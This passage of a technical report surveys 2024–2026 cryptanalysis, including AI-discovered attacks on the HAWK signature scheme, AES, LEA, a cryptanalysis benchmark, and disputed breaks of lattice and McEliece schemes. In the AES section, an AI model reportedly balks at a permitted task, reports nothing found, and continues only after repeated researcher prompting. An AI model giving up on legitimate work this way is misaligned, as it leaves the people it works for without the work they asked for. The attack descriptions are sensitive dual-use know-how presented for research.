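Existing machines are far smaller than any of these designs. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest, such as IBM's 1,121-qubit Condor chip, at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. The experiments with the most logical qubits used 48, on a Quantinuum machine, and 96, on a system from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. Google's 105-qubit Willow chip has operated with an error rate below the surface code's threshold.

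Atoms are ahead in qubit count. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 in one array, though without computing anything, and have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500. Each error-correction cycle in those experiments took several milliseconds, while Cain and colleagues assume one millisecond. They acknowledge that combining the necessary abilities in one machine will take substantial engineering.

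Governments have set deadlines without waiting for such a machine. In a draft plan from November 2024, NIST proposed to deprecate RSA-2048 after 2030 and to disallow RSA and elliptic-curve schemes of every size after 2035. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to identify by 2028 what they have to replace, finish the most urgent work by 2031 and complete the migration by 2035. Google's target is 2029. Replacing encryption is more urgent than replacing signatures, because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists.

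### Will the last step look sudden?

Babbush and colleagues argue that quantum computing advances by overcoming separate obstacles, such as getting error rates below a threshold or linking several modules, so the number of qubits is a poor measure of how close anyone is to breaking real keys. If a team overcomes all the obstacles while its machine is still small, it may need very little time to go from breaking a 32-bit elliptic curve to breaking a 256-bit one. They warn that a public demonstration on a 32-bit curve could be a sign that it's already too late to migrate.

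Rough arithmetic supports them. Their circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key length, and the number of gates grows roughly with the cube of the length. A 256-bit key therefore takes 8 times as many logical qubits as a 32-bit key and about 500 times as many gates. The longer computation also requires more reliable logical qubits, but below the error-correction threshold, the added reliability takes fairly few extra physical qubits. With physical error rates of 0.1%, the whole machine would have to be only about 15 times larger.

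A 32-bit curve is also trivial for an ordinary computer, which needs about 2^16 steps. Quantum computers won't set a record until they can break curves longer than the 117 bits that the 2016 team managed with programmable chips. By the same arithmetic, breaking a 117-bit key takes about a third as many physical qubits as breaking a 256-bit key. The record for the largest key broken would therefore show almost no quantum progress until shortly before the keys in use are at risk.

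The engineering measures are more informative. Outsiders can follow the number of logical qubits, their error rates and the number of gates a machine can perform before it fails, all of which still have to improve a great deal. The largest logical-qubit count, 96, is about a twelfth of what Google's smaller circuit needs, and those 96 qubits are not reliable enough to run tens of millions of gates. These measures give warning only if developers keep publishing their results. Babbush and colleagues expect developers to become more secretive as they get closer to a working machine, and think the first sign of one could be stolen cryptocurrency.

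Better algorithms can also bring the date forward by reducing the number of qubits needed, so a machine once considered too small may turn out to be large enough. For a 256-bit curve, the estimate fell from 9 million qubits to half a million in a single paper.

If somebody factors RSA-2048 on a quantum computer in 2035, the factoring record, which grew by 4.5 digits a year between 1988 and 2020, would rise from 250 digits to 617. AI Impacts' formula would count this as a discontinuity of about 67 years, although Shor's algorithm would have been public for 41 years.

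## The HAWK signature scheme, 2026: an attack found by an AI model

AI tools have helped shrink the circuits for Shor's algorithm, but people devised all the attacks described so far. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had entered the third round of NIST's contest in May. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

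### A disguised grid

HAWK relies on the *lattice isomorphism problem*. Two lattices are isomorphic if some rotation or reflection carries one onto the other, and the problem is to find it (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*).

HAWK uses the simplest possible lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. The secret key is a basis of this grid, and the public key reveals only the lengths of the basis vectors and the angles between them. For the basis (5, 8) and (8, 13) of the two-dimensional grid, the public key would be 5² + 8² = 89, 5 × 8 + 8 × 13 = 144 and 8² + 13² = 233. An attacker can calculate from these numbers that x copies of the first vector plus y copies of the second have a squared length of 89x² + 288xy + 233y². This equals 1 for x = 13 and y = −8, so that combination must lie along one of the grid's axes. Anyone who finds all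 the axes has a working key. Finding them is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK-512 uses 1,024.

Slides by Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, describe how the scheme signs a message. The message's hash determines a target. The signer uses the secret basis to convert the target to ordinary coordinates and picks a grid point near it, which is simple because the signer can choose a whole number for each coordinate separately. The signer then converts that point back, and anyone can use the public key to check that it is close to the target.

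This makes HAWK fast. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) lists its advantages as quick signing and verification, 555-byte signatures (less than a quarter the size of ML-DSA's), and no need for floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to implement safely. HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine that NIST moved to the third round.

HAWK keeps its keys small by writing its vectors as polynomials in a symbol ζ, with n coefficients and the rule ζ^n = −1. The secret key B and the public key Q are both 2 × 2 matrices of these polynomials. The polynomials have symmetries, which are substitutions for ζ that preserve all sums and products. One replaces ζ with −ζ, which changes the sign of every odd power. Another, called complex conjugation, replaces ζ with 1/ζ.

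### Earlier attacks on related problems

The mathematical problem behind HAWK was new to cryptography, and researchers had been solving easier versions of it. In 2024 a French team found a polynomial-time attack for number systems whose every copy inside the complex numbers contains only real numbers. *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP*, by Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden, extended the attack to every number system with at least one such copy. HAWK's number system has none, because it contains a square root of −1.

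Also in 2024, another team found a symmetry that broke the assumption behind HAWK's proof of security against forgery, and the designers had to amend the assumption. Van Gent and Pulles then proved that knowing a further symmetry of the right kind would halve HAWK's bits of security. When NIST advanced HAWK in May 2026, it asked for more analysis of this problem. In June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) claimed a polynomial-time attack, but one of its assumptions soon proved false.

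### Finding the hidden symmetry

In ordinary coordinates, replacing ζ with −ζ flips the signs of half the coordinates, which maps the grid onto itself. The public key hides those coordinates, so an attacker can't see how the symmetry acts on the disguised grid. Mythos found a way to recover this information.

Let τ(B) denote the secret matrix B with ζ replaced by −ζ. The attack looks for the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B), which describes the symmetry in public terms. Straznickas and Weis, the Anthropic researchers who wrote the paper, present the attack in three steps.

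1. Build a lattice that contains V. Applying τ to V gives its inverse. V has determinant 1, so its inverse contains the same four entries in a different arrangement, two of them with opposite signs. A second condition, which also involves complex conjugation, links V to Q and τ(Q), both of which are public. Since both conditions are linear equations, routine algebra gives all their whole-number solutions, which form a lattice of n dimensions.
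2. Find the shortest vectors. Apart from a rotation and a change of scale, the new lattice is a grid with a spacing of 1 in n/2 + 1 directions and √2 in the others. V points in one of the directions with the smaller spacing. In 2023 Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, had published an algorithm that finds the axes of an ordinary grid by solving shortest-vector problems in about half as many dimensions. Straznickas and Weis proved that it also works here, with problems in at most n/2 + 1 dimensions.
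3. Identify V and extract the key. Step 2 yields n + 2 candidates, or 258 for HAWK-256. Changing the sign of a whole number doesn't affect whether it is odd or even, so B and τ(B) agree modulo 2, and V equals the identity matrix modulo 2. Only V and −V pass this test. The points that the symmetry leaves in place form an ordinary grid of n dimensions, and running Ducas's algorithm on it gives a working secret key.

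To illustrate the test in step 3, suppose a toy key B has rows (1, ζ) and (0, 1). Then V has rows (1, −2ζ) and (0, 1), so it equals the identity matrix modulo 2.

Earlier attacks on this type of problem had used only complex conjugation. With complex conjugation alone, the same construction gives a lattice of dimension 3n/2 instead of n, because the second condition rules out fewer solutions.

### Half the bits, but still exponential

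The attack halves the dimension of the search, which roughly halves the bits of security. Anthropic reports that breaking HAWK-256 now takes 2^38 operations, down from 2^64. That is a large drop, but unlike the attack on SIKE, the attack on HAWK doesn't run in polynomial time.

The test runs are consistent with exponential growth. On one processor core, recovering a key took 1.4 seconds for n = 32, 19 seconds for n = 64 and 8.6 minutes for n = 128. A HAWK-256 key (n = 256) took a few hours on a server with 96 cores. Successive doublings of n multiplied the work by 14, then 27, then very roughly 2,000. For a polynomial-time attack, this factor would level off. The factor of 2,000 is less comparable because the largest runs used a different search method.

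Designers could restore HAWK's security by doubling n, but the larger keys and signatures would remove much of the reason for choosing it. They could also switch to polynomials with fewer symmetries. Straznickas and Weis show that some choices of ζ leave complex conjugation as the only symmetry of the required kind, which blocks the attack. They estimate that a version of the attack using only complex conjugation would still reduce the dimension of the search by about 28%. They tried and failed to halve the dimension a second time, but they leave open whether HAWK's extra structure would allow it. The attack doesn't apply to Falcon, a lattice signature scheme that NIST is already standardising.

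### Sixty hours and $100,000

Anthropic says that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours, spread over a week, and cost roughly $100,000 at its customer prices for the model. Several copies of Mythos worked together with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack was sound. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

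Nobody outside the company has confirmed these details. The $100,000 doesn't include staff time, and Anthropic's post gives no figure for failed attempts on other schemes. The paper similarly describes the human role as directing, organising and verifying the AI's work. It also thanks HAWK's designers for pointing out earlier work that deserved credit, and says that giving credit correctly is harder when an AI has done much of the research.

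The attack is well confirmed. Straznickas and Weis recovered the secret keys of two HAWK-256 public keys made with the official software, and their published program checks each recovered key by signing a message with it. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. According to Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), a cryptographer replied about five hours after the public announcement that the result checked out, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers had already known about the attack for weeks, so the 17 hours don't show how quickly they could evaluate it.

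### Two weaker attacks and the forum's reaction

Two other attacks on HAWK appeared within two weeks. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes one of them, an anonymous preprint dated 17 July. Hengyi Luo later claimed authorship on NIST's forum and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with minimal human guidance. It uses a different method from Anthropic's attack and requires searches in 3n/4 + 1 dimensions, which for HAWK-512 is 385 dimensions instead of 257. By the Core-SVP rule of thumb, one search takes 2^112 operations, compared with 2^75 for Anthropic's attack and the designers' estimate of 2^132.

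On 30 July Mureau and Pellet-Mary published an attack that requires the same dimension as Luo's. They started from a 2025 result that translates HAWK's problem into one about quaternions, an extension of the complex numbers in which xy and yx can differ. They describe the three attacks as concurrent and suspect hidden similarities, since all three lead to grids with spacings of 1 and √2. HAWK would therefore probably have lost some of its security that summer even without Mythos, though it is less clear that anyone would soon have halved its security.

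Cong Ling, a co-author of the June claim, wrote on the forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". His group had also published a way to halve the dimension of a related problem, which he thought might have led to an attack on HAWK. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who writes Cryptography Engineering, called the HAWK result very meaningful but said that it involves no fundamentally new mathematics and applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Saarinen agrees that HAWK's designers already knew most of the attack's ingredients.

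Saarinen also used AI models to extend an attack on McEliece encryption, and solved five public challenges from a 2023–24 contest. The hardest was rated at 252 bits and took about six minutes on a laptop, whereas the contest's best result had been 83 bits. The ratings assume a crude exhaustive search, and the attack works only for particular parameters, so it doesn't threaten Classic McEliece. Saarinen published the secret keys, so others can check his results without trusting him or the models.

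### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's second result, the attack on 7 of AES's 10 rounds, is much harder to check. It improves on a 2013 attack in which the attacker first builds an enormous table of patterns that the middle rounds can produce. The attacker then guesses nine bytes of key material from the outer rounds, works inwards from the encrypted messages, and looks up the resulting pattern in the table.

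Mythos found a way to summarise each pattern so that the result is the same whatever the value of one of the nine bytes. The attacker no longer has to guess that byte, which saves a factor of 256. At first, computing each summary took about 2^19 table lookups, which was more work than it saved. Further shortcuts reduced this to about 2^8.6 lookups.

Together these steps account for the 200- to 800-fold speedup, but the attack still needs 2^105 chosen messages. Cryptanalysts often rate such attacks by the largest of their time, data and memory requirements, and by that measure this one is no improvement. A rebalanced version lowers that maximum from 2^99 to 2^96.3, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*. This 2.7-bit gain on a record that had stood for 13 years is equivalent to about four years of falling hardware prices.

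Mythos was reluctant to attempt the problem and reported finding nothing on AES because "this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". An Anthropic researcher replied that the models needed a lot of prompting because they assumed the task was impossible, and Mythos rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days the researcher sent three more substantive messages, all telling the model to keep looking for something worth publishing, and one of them stopped it from switching to a different cipher. The model may have done the mathematics, but it would have given up if nobody had insisted on the target.

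Mythos produced the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They weren't cryptographers, and Anthropic says its staff spent several hundred hours learning the field and preparing the paper. Nobody can run an attack that takes 2^89 operations, so the researchers had to check the argument itself. Green doubts whether the speedup would survive once someone worked out every detail. He considers verification the main bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that only look real. A formal proof in Lean helps only if an expert confirms that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

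Saarinen argued on NIST's forum that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller version of the scheme. Daniel Apon, who had checked the HAWK attack, called for a common standard for judging such claims before they overwhelm human reviewers.

### LEA and Serpent

Anthropic also reported preliminary attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers. One was LEA, an internationally standardised 24-round cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. An hour on an eight-core machine is about 2^46 cycles, so the work fell by roughly 40 bits, equivalent to 60 years of progress at 18 months per bit. By this rough calculation, the jump was larger than the one for HAWK-256.

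The other attack recovers keys from a version of Serpent reduced to 6 of its 32 rounds. Serpent came second to Rijndael in the AES contest. Published attacks on the 6-round version needed more than 2^70 message pairs and 2^90 decryptions. Anthropic had not released a paper on either attack when it announced these results. It was still working out how many messages the LEA attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, and whether the attack extends to 14 rounds.

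Green expects symmetric ciphers to resist AI better than public-key schemes, because designers deliberately make them messy. The small gain on AES fits that view, but the LEA result suggests that how closely people have studied a cipher matters too.

### CryptanalysisBench

Anthropic chose these targets and reported its successes, so these reports don't show how often a model succeeds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 schemes, most of them entries in four NIST competitions. Three of its eight authors work at Anthropic, and two of those three also wrote the AES paper.

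The first tier contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second contains 142 schemes, nearly all with no known practical attack, which the models attack both at full strength and in weakened versions. A third group, the challenge set, consists of production ciphers such as AES with just enough rounds that the best known attack takes too much computation to run.

The model gets a scheme's source code and must write a program that breaks the scheme. A separate process holds the secret keys and answers only the queries that the security definition allows. The benchmark reruns the program against new keys. If the task is to tell two cases apart, the program must be right in at least 17 of 20 trials, which guessing achieves about once in a thousand attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of two runs, with two hours per run.

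| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known practical break | 85.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
| Weakened, easy | 35.7 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Weakened, medium | 23.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| Weakened, hard | 16.9 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| No known practical break, full strength | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

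The last row covers 14 different schemes that the models broke at full strength. Only two of those attacks, on SpoC and KINDI, revealed flaws in the design. Ten others exploited programming errors, and two exploited gaps in the specification.

SpoC encrypts data and protects it against tampering. One version skips an initial scrambling step if the message is empty. An attacker can compare the responses to an empty message and a one-block message to work out the cipher's internal state, then run the cipher backwards to get the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently.

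KINDI is a public-key scheme whose designers omitted a standard safety check to save time, relying on a supposed proof that only one ciphertext could produce any given key. Mythos 5 found that the proof is wrong. Slightly altered ciphertexts can produce the same key, and an attacker can recover the secret by observing which alterations leave the key unchanged.

Fluri and colleagues found that most failures occurred in carrying out an attack rather than in choosing one. When its time limit was raised from two hours to 16, Mythos 5 solved 47 of the 49 first-tier schemes, up from 42. It broke SIKE after 8.9 hours, using Castryck and Decru's published method. Earlier models did much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved nine of the 49, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none.

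The benchmark has several limits. It counts only attacks that someone can run, so the AES result and the estimates for HAWK-512 would not count. Claude Opus 4.8 helped design many of the weakened versions and sometimes introduced flaws that the original schemes don't have. These flaws account for eight or nine of each model's successes. Fluri and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work. A model may also reproduce a published attack from memory instead of discovering it.

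The benchmark includes AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, to test whether models rely on memorized attacks. A paper from May 2026, later than the models' stated training data, showed how to recover a secret used with several different public values. Its main method needs as few as 11 values. Two of the six models tested succeeded with 25, using a trick that isn't in the paper, but none succeeded with 15 or 11. No model rediscovered the paper's main method, even when enough values were available to make it the attack needing the least computation.

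## Announced breaks that were disputed or refuted, 2024–2026

Unlike the attack on HAWK, several breaks announced in the same years did not hold up. Two of them were presented as polynomial-time quantum algorithms for the lattice problems behind most post-quantum schemes, and would have mattered far more if correct.

In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum algorithm for learning with errors, the problem that underlies FrodoKEM and, in a more structured form, ML-KEM. Eight days later Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step. Chen didn't know how to fix it and withdrew the claim. In a 2026 interview (*AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, Security Cryptography Whatever), the lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert recalled that the algorithm covered the parameters of some elaborate schemes but perhaps not those of basic encryption. He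 doubted that this limit would have mattered for long, since other researchers would have extended a working method.

### The guessing-game attack on HAWK

On 25 June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues published a claim that an attacker could recover a HAWK key in polynomial time. Their algorithm makes random choices and starts again if they fail a test. Each round takes polynomial time, so the whole attack does too if the number of rounds is also polynomial.

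That number depends on *ideals*, which are sets of numbers closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the number system. For example, the even numbers are an ideal in the whole numbers. This ideal is *principal*, meaning that it consists of all the multiples of a single number, in this case 2. In more complicated number systems, most ideals aren't principal. The attack needs a principal ideal, and the paper's fourth heuristic was that the chance of getting one is roughly 1/n.

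Saarinen tested this on small versions. With n = 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded, and with n = 16, none of 51 did. Fifty-one attempts are too few to show a decline, because even at the earlier success rate, all 51 would fail about 70% of the time. The *class number* is better evidence, because the chance that a random ideal is principal is about one in the class number. Its typical value rose from 242 to 87,330 when n doubled, a factor of about 360, whereas the heuristic allows for a factor of about two. Saarinen concluded that the number of rounds grows faster than exponentially.

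Two small sizes can't prove a growth rate, but Cong Ling, a co-author of the claim, accepted that the heuristic was invalid. The refutation took ten days. Nelson and colleagues had said from the start, in their abstract, that they hadn't yet tested their heuristics and so didn't claim to have broken HAWK.

### Simon and the dihedral coset problem

In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose earlier work led to Shor's algorithm, announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the *dihedral coset problem*. Shor's algorithm finds a hidden shift among the rotations of a regular polygon with an enormous number of sides. The dihedral group also includes the polygon's reflections, and adding them seems to remove most of a quantum computer's advantage. In the dihedral coset problem, the computer has to find a number s from many samples, each a superposition of a random number x, tagged 0, and x + s, tagged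 1.

Oded Regev showed in 2004 that a fast solution to the dihedral coset problem would also solve approximate shortest-vector problems in lattices. His own method needed a fast way to solve random subset-sum problems, which nobody has found. The best known alternative, from 2005, takes about 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c. Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, claimed to avoid subset sum by erasing leftover data from the quantum computation with a different technique. Doliskani (2021) had made a similar claim in *On The Dihedral Coset Problem* but withdrew it in less than a day.

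The security consultant Marin Ivezic followed the checking of Simon's paper day by day in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Simon's paper became public on 6 August. By 9 August a Discord group that included Bernstein and Simon himself had found gaps in the proofs of two lemmas. Simon revised the paper on 11 August, and Daniel Apon, a former NIST cryptographer, answered the same night with a counterexample to the new argument.

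These objections did not rule out that the algorithm might work. Bernstein's *Relaxing constraints in Simon's algorithm* (2026) described a more general version that seemed to fit the same intuition and included much faster cases. He stressed that this was not evidence for or against either version.

On 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the algorithm can't work. Each sample comes with a random label that is needed to interpret it. Simon's algorithm behaves almost identically if it is given only the leading third of every label, which isn't enough to find s. Any algorithm of this type that uses so little of the labels can guess the last bit of s only about 2^(−n/3) better than a coin toss, up to a polynomial factor.

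In *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm*, Guo and Yang (2026) later gave complete proofs for precise versions of three of the lemmas, but the algorithm still provably fails. Simon posted another revision on 8 October. Ivezic reports that Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn their result as of 11 October.

### McEliece's disguised code

The McEliece scheme of 1978 is still in dispute. It uses an *error-correcting code*, which adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct transmission errors. The public key is a table G of zeros and ones with k rows and n columns. To encrypt a k-bit message, the sender adds up the rows of G at the positions where the message has a 1 (with 1 + 1 = 0), then deliberately flips t randomly chosen bits of the result. The key's owner built G from a *Goppa code*, whose secret structure makes the flipped bits easy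 to find.

To everyone else, the code looks random. The generic attack, *information-set decoding*, is to guess k positions without errors and solve linear equations for the message. In the smallest version of Classic McEliece, k is 2,720, n is 3,488 and t is 64, so a random guess avoids every error with a probability of about 2^(−143). With refinements, the attack takes about 2^151 bit operations. The half-bit-a-year improvement described earlier was in attacks of this kind.

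### Holding out a column

In *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026) published a much faster way to tell G from a random table. They found it in August while trying unsuccessfully to build a system for looking up database entries privately.

We can think of the columns of G as points in a high-dimensional space. In a random table the points are scattered, but in a Goppa key they lie on a hidden curve. Similarly, five points in general position in a plane determine exactly one conic, such as an ellipse or a parabola. The points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16) determine the parabola y = x². If a sixth point also lies on that parabola, such as (5, 25), it probably wasn't chosen at random.

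The distinguisher works in the same way.

1. Hide one column.
2. Find the polynomials of a chosen degree d that are zero at every other column, along with all their derivatives of order below s.
3. Check whether those polynomials are also zero at the hidden column.

Along the hidden curve, each polynomial reduces to a polynomial in one variable of degree at most dD, where D is the degree of the curve. Each of the n − 1 visible columns counts as s zeros, because the derivatives vanish there too. A non-zero polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so if s(n − 1) is greater than dD, the polynomial must be zero along the whole curve, including at the hidden column. Without the derivatives, this argument fails for codes in which k is more than half of n, including Classic McEliece, where k is 73% to 80% of n.

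With a random table, the test fails often enough that repeating it with other hidden columns gives a reliable answer. Ghoshal and colleagues proved this without heuristics and showed that the running time is quasipolynomial. Ivezic's *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (2026) gives their estimates as 2^114 bit operations for the smallest version and 2^124 for the largest, compared with 2^151 and 2^287 for generic decoding. But the distinguisher needs 13 to 380 exabytes of memory, and the operation counts exclude data movement.

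### Recognising a key and recovering it

A distinguisher doesn't reveal the key or any message. Bernstein made this point in 2024 on behalf of Classic McEliece's designers, replying to Randriam's forum post about an earlier distinguisher, *Structural analysis of McEliece asymptotically better than generic decoding* (2024). RSA keys are also easy to tell from random numbers of the same length (they are never even, for example), but this doesn't help anyone factor them. Classic McEliece's security argument assumes only that attackers can't recover a random message from its encryption, not that public keys look random.

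Peikert was more worried, because methods that detect hidden structure can often be extended to find it. Ghoshal and colleagues already had such an extension for decrypting messages. They add the encrypted message to G as an extra row and run the test at every column. Positions without an error provably pass, while the expectation that those with an error should fail is heuristic. The test identified every error in 1,769 of 1,800 trials on binary Goppa codes. They couldn't run the full attack on such a code, since the smallest suitable example requires solving a linear system of dimension about 2^27. They describe the computation needed at real sizes as "far beyond practical reach".

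On 20 August, Vedenev (2026) proposed in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes* to recover the key itself by reconstructing the hidden structure from the holdout polynomials. In the first version, he combined equations from several held-out columns and assumed the equations were independent.

Six days later Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, showed that they weren't. In his experiments, the first few columns each added many new equations, but just before there were enough for the attack, each further column added only one. He concluded that, under a stated condition, the largest version would need more than 259 columns and over 2^1500 operations.

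Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of “Holdout” Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, estimated that the attacks would take 2^127 to 2^145 bit operations and roughly 350 terabytes to 80 petabytes of memory. Every operation count is below the minimum that NIST set for the version's security category, but he excluded memory traffic and assumed that the polynomials uniquely identify enough of the secret values.

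On 7 October Vedenev replaced his attack with one that needs essentially a single run of the distinguisher. He says none of Apon's objections apply to it. The new attack uses the polynomials to work out the curve's direction, curvature and higher derivatives at the held-out column, and recovers the rest of the key from these. In his revision of 13 November, he estimates that the attack takes 2^90 to 2^101 bit operations, excluding memory access. At the price NIST's team assumed for custom hardware, 2^90 operations would cost about $2,000, so the attack's cost depends almost entirely on memory and on whether Vedenev's heuristics hold for full-size keys.

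### The designers' objections

Classic McEliece's designers had answered an earlier attack in June. The first version of the abstract of *A Heuristic Subexponential Attack on the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues, 2026) included the sentence "This breaks the scheme", which was removed two days later to avoid misunderstanding. In *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* (2026), the Classic McEliece Team pointed out that the attack would take about 2^610 operations on the smallest version of the scheme. Trying all 2^256 seeds from which the software generates keys would recover a key faster.

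The designers also objected to the test cases, which use unusually small values of t that make structural attacks easier. These cases came from the same Technology Innovation Institute (TII) contest as the McEliece challenges that Saarinen solved. The largest demonstration by Briaud and colleagues took 64,000 seconds, whereas generic decoding software from 2008 decrypts a message at the same size in 0.17 seconds on one processor core.

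The objection about the amount of computation doesn't apply to the holdout attacks, which need far fewer than 2^256 operations. The objection to the test cases still applies. Vedenev solved three TII challenges, two previously unsolved, and reports success on small random codes, but neither result shows that his heuristics hold at full size. The designers recommend a different set of challenges with realistic proportions, of which attackers have solved the 28 smallest. Ivezic had found no reply to the holdout distinguisher by 10 August, and Saarinen knew of none on 16 August.

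Users have had to choose algorithms before disputes about their security were settled. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had recommended Classic McEliece since 2020 and reaffirmed that recommendation in January 2026. According to Ivezic's *Classic McEliece* (2026), the BSI was advising against new deployments by 2 October, although no practical attack exists.

### A jump or a run of steps?

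The holdout distinguisher came after a long series of structural results. The first, *A Distinguisher for High Rate McEliece Cryptosystems* (Faugère, Gauthier-Umaña et al., 2013), worked only when t was very small. *The syzygy distinguisher* (Randriambololona, 2024) removed that restriction but relied on a heuristic. *Distinguishing Goppa codes using higher-order vanishing* (Hemmert and Wiemers, 2025) used polynomials whose derivatives also vanish, as the holdout method does. *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing* (Hemmert, 2026) turned that distinguisher into a key-recovery attack, which Hemmert conjectured would require about as much computation.

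| Date | Result | Type | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Randriambololona | distinguisher | 2^529 (smallest version) |
| September 2025 | Hemmert and Wiemers | distinguisher | 2^298 to 2^691 |
| June 2026 | Briaud and colleagues | key recovery | 2^610 (smallest version) |
| August 2026 | Ghoshal and colleagues | distinguisher | 2^114 to 2^124 |
| September 2026 | Saarinen | key recovery, conditional | 2^127 to 2^145 |
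| November 2026 | Vedenev | key recovery, heuristic | 2^90 to 2^101 |

The August result continued a steep trend set by earlier distinguishers. If 2^298 is the figure for the smallest version, the estimate fell by 231 bits in the 14 months to September 2025 and by another 184 bits in the next 11. Both rates are about 200 bits a year, so AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of almost zero. However, two intervals are weak evidence of a trend, and the estimates before August didn't matter in practice because they were all above 2^256.

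For decades, the fastest known attack for reading a message had improved by only half a bit a year. If Vedenev's estimate is right, the work required for the smallest version then fell from 2^151 to about 2^90 operations within three months. That 61-bit drop equals the gain from about 90 years of falling hardware prices. Specialists who followed the distinguishers could see structural attacks improving quickly, but users who compared only the best attacks would have had almost no warning.

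### Checking claims with AI

Nobody has a quantum computer that could run Chen's or Simon's algorithm, so reviewers had to study the proofs. Even attacks that come with a demonstration need checking. A 1991 Eurocrypt paper claimed to break McEliece with n = 1,024 in about 60 hours on a PC and reported a live demonstration, but according to the Classic McEliece Team, the demonstration used n = 63 and t = 5.

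AI tools have made some of this checking faster. Saarinen built his test of the guessing-game attack in two days with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and perhaps a few hundred prompts. Elena Kirshanova, who had worked on the link between Simon's problem and lattices, reported that an AI-assisted analysis had found a possible bug in one of his lemmas. Gupte and colleagues released Lean code for their impossibility proof.

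AI also contributes to the attacks. Ghoshal and colleagues found their main results without it, but used OpenAI's Codex to verify them, draft some of the proofs and improve the concrete resource estimates. Ivezic expects those estimates to be the most disputed part of the paper. *HOVER* (2026) describes Saarinen's own attack on the TII challenges. A language model found the attack's main shortcut, which replaces a slow search in Hemmert's attack with linear algebra.

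Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents generate large numbers of possible attacks on published schemes. Almost all of the attacks failed exact tests. They accepted an attack only if it came with a concrete example that others could check and a control case to rule out false positives. Eight constructions failed by their designers' own standards. One was a commitment scheme that was supposed to bind its user to a single message but could be opened to reveal any message. None of the attacks solved an underlying hard problem.

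Some recent announcements are harder to assess. The New Statesman's *Anthropic model identifies theoretical weaknesses in lattice-based encryption* (2026), published in Ghana on 1 December, reports that an unreleased Claude model found an algorithm that in theory solves the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For real parameters, the algorithm is "dramatically slower than the methods that already exist". Denar.mk's *Речиси седум милиони биткоини се соочуваат со квантна закана* reports that, around the same time, the US National Security Agency and two other government offices warned of AI-assisted findings that affect cryptography already in use. They said there was no immediate, widespread threat, but did not name the algorithms or methods, so outsiders can't test the claim.

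## How long the necessary mathematics had been available

Castryck and Decru broke SIKE with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published 25 years earlier. If many attacks are like this, the literature contains other published results that would make an attack possible but that nobody has yet applied to the right scheme. Breaks would then look sudden because most of the work had already been done. AI forecasters call such accumulated, unused potential an overhang.

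One way to test the idea is to measure how long each ingredient was available before an attack used it. An attack can't come before its target, though, and 14 of those 25 years passed before anyone proposed SIDH, the key exchange inside SIKE. The table therefore counts the lag from whichever came later, the ingredient or the target.

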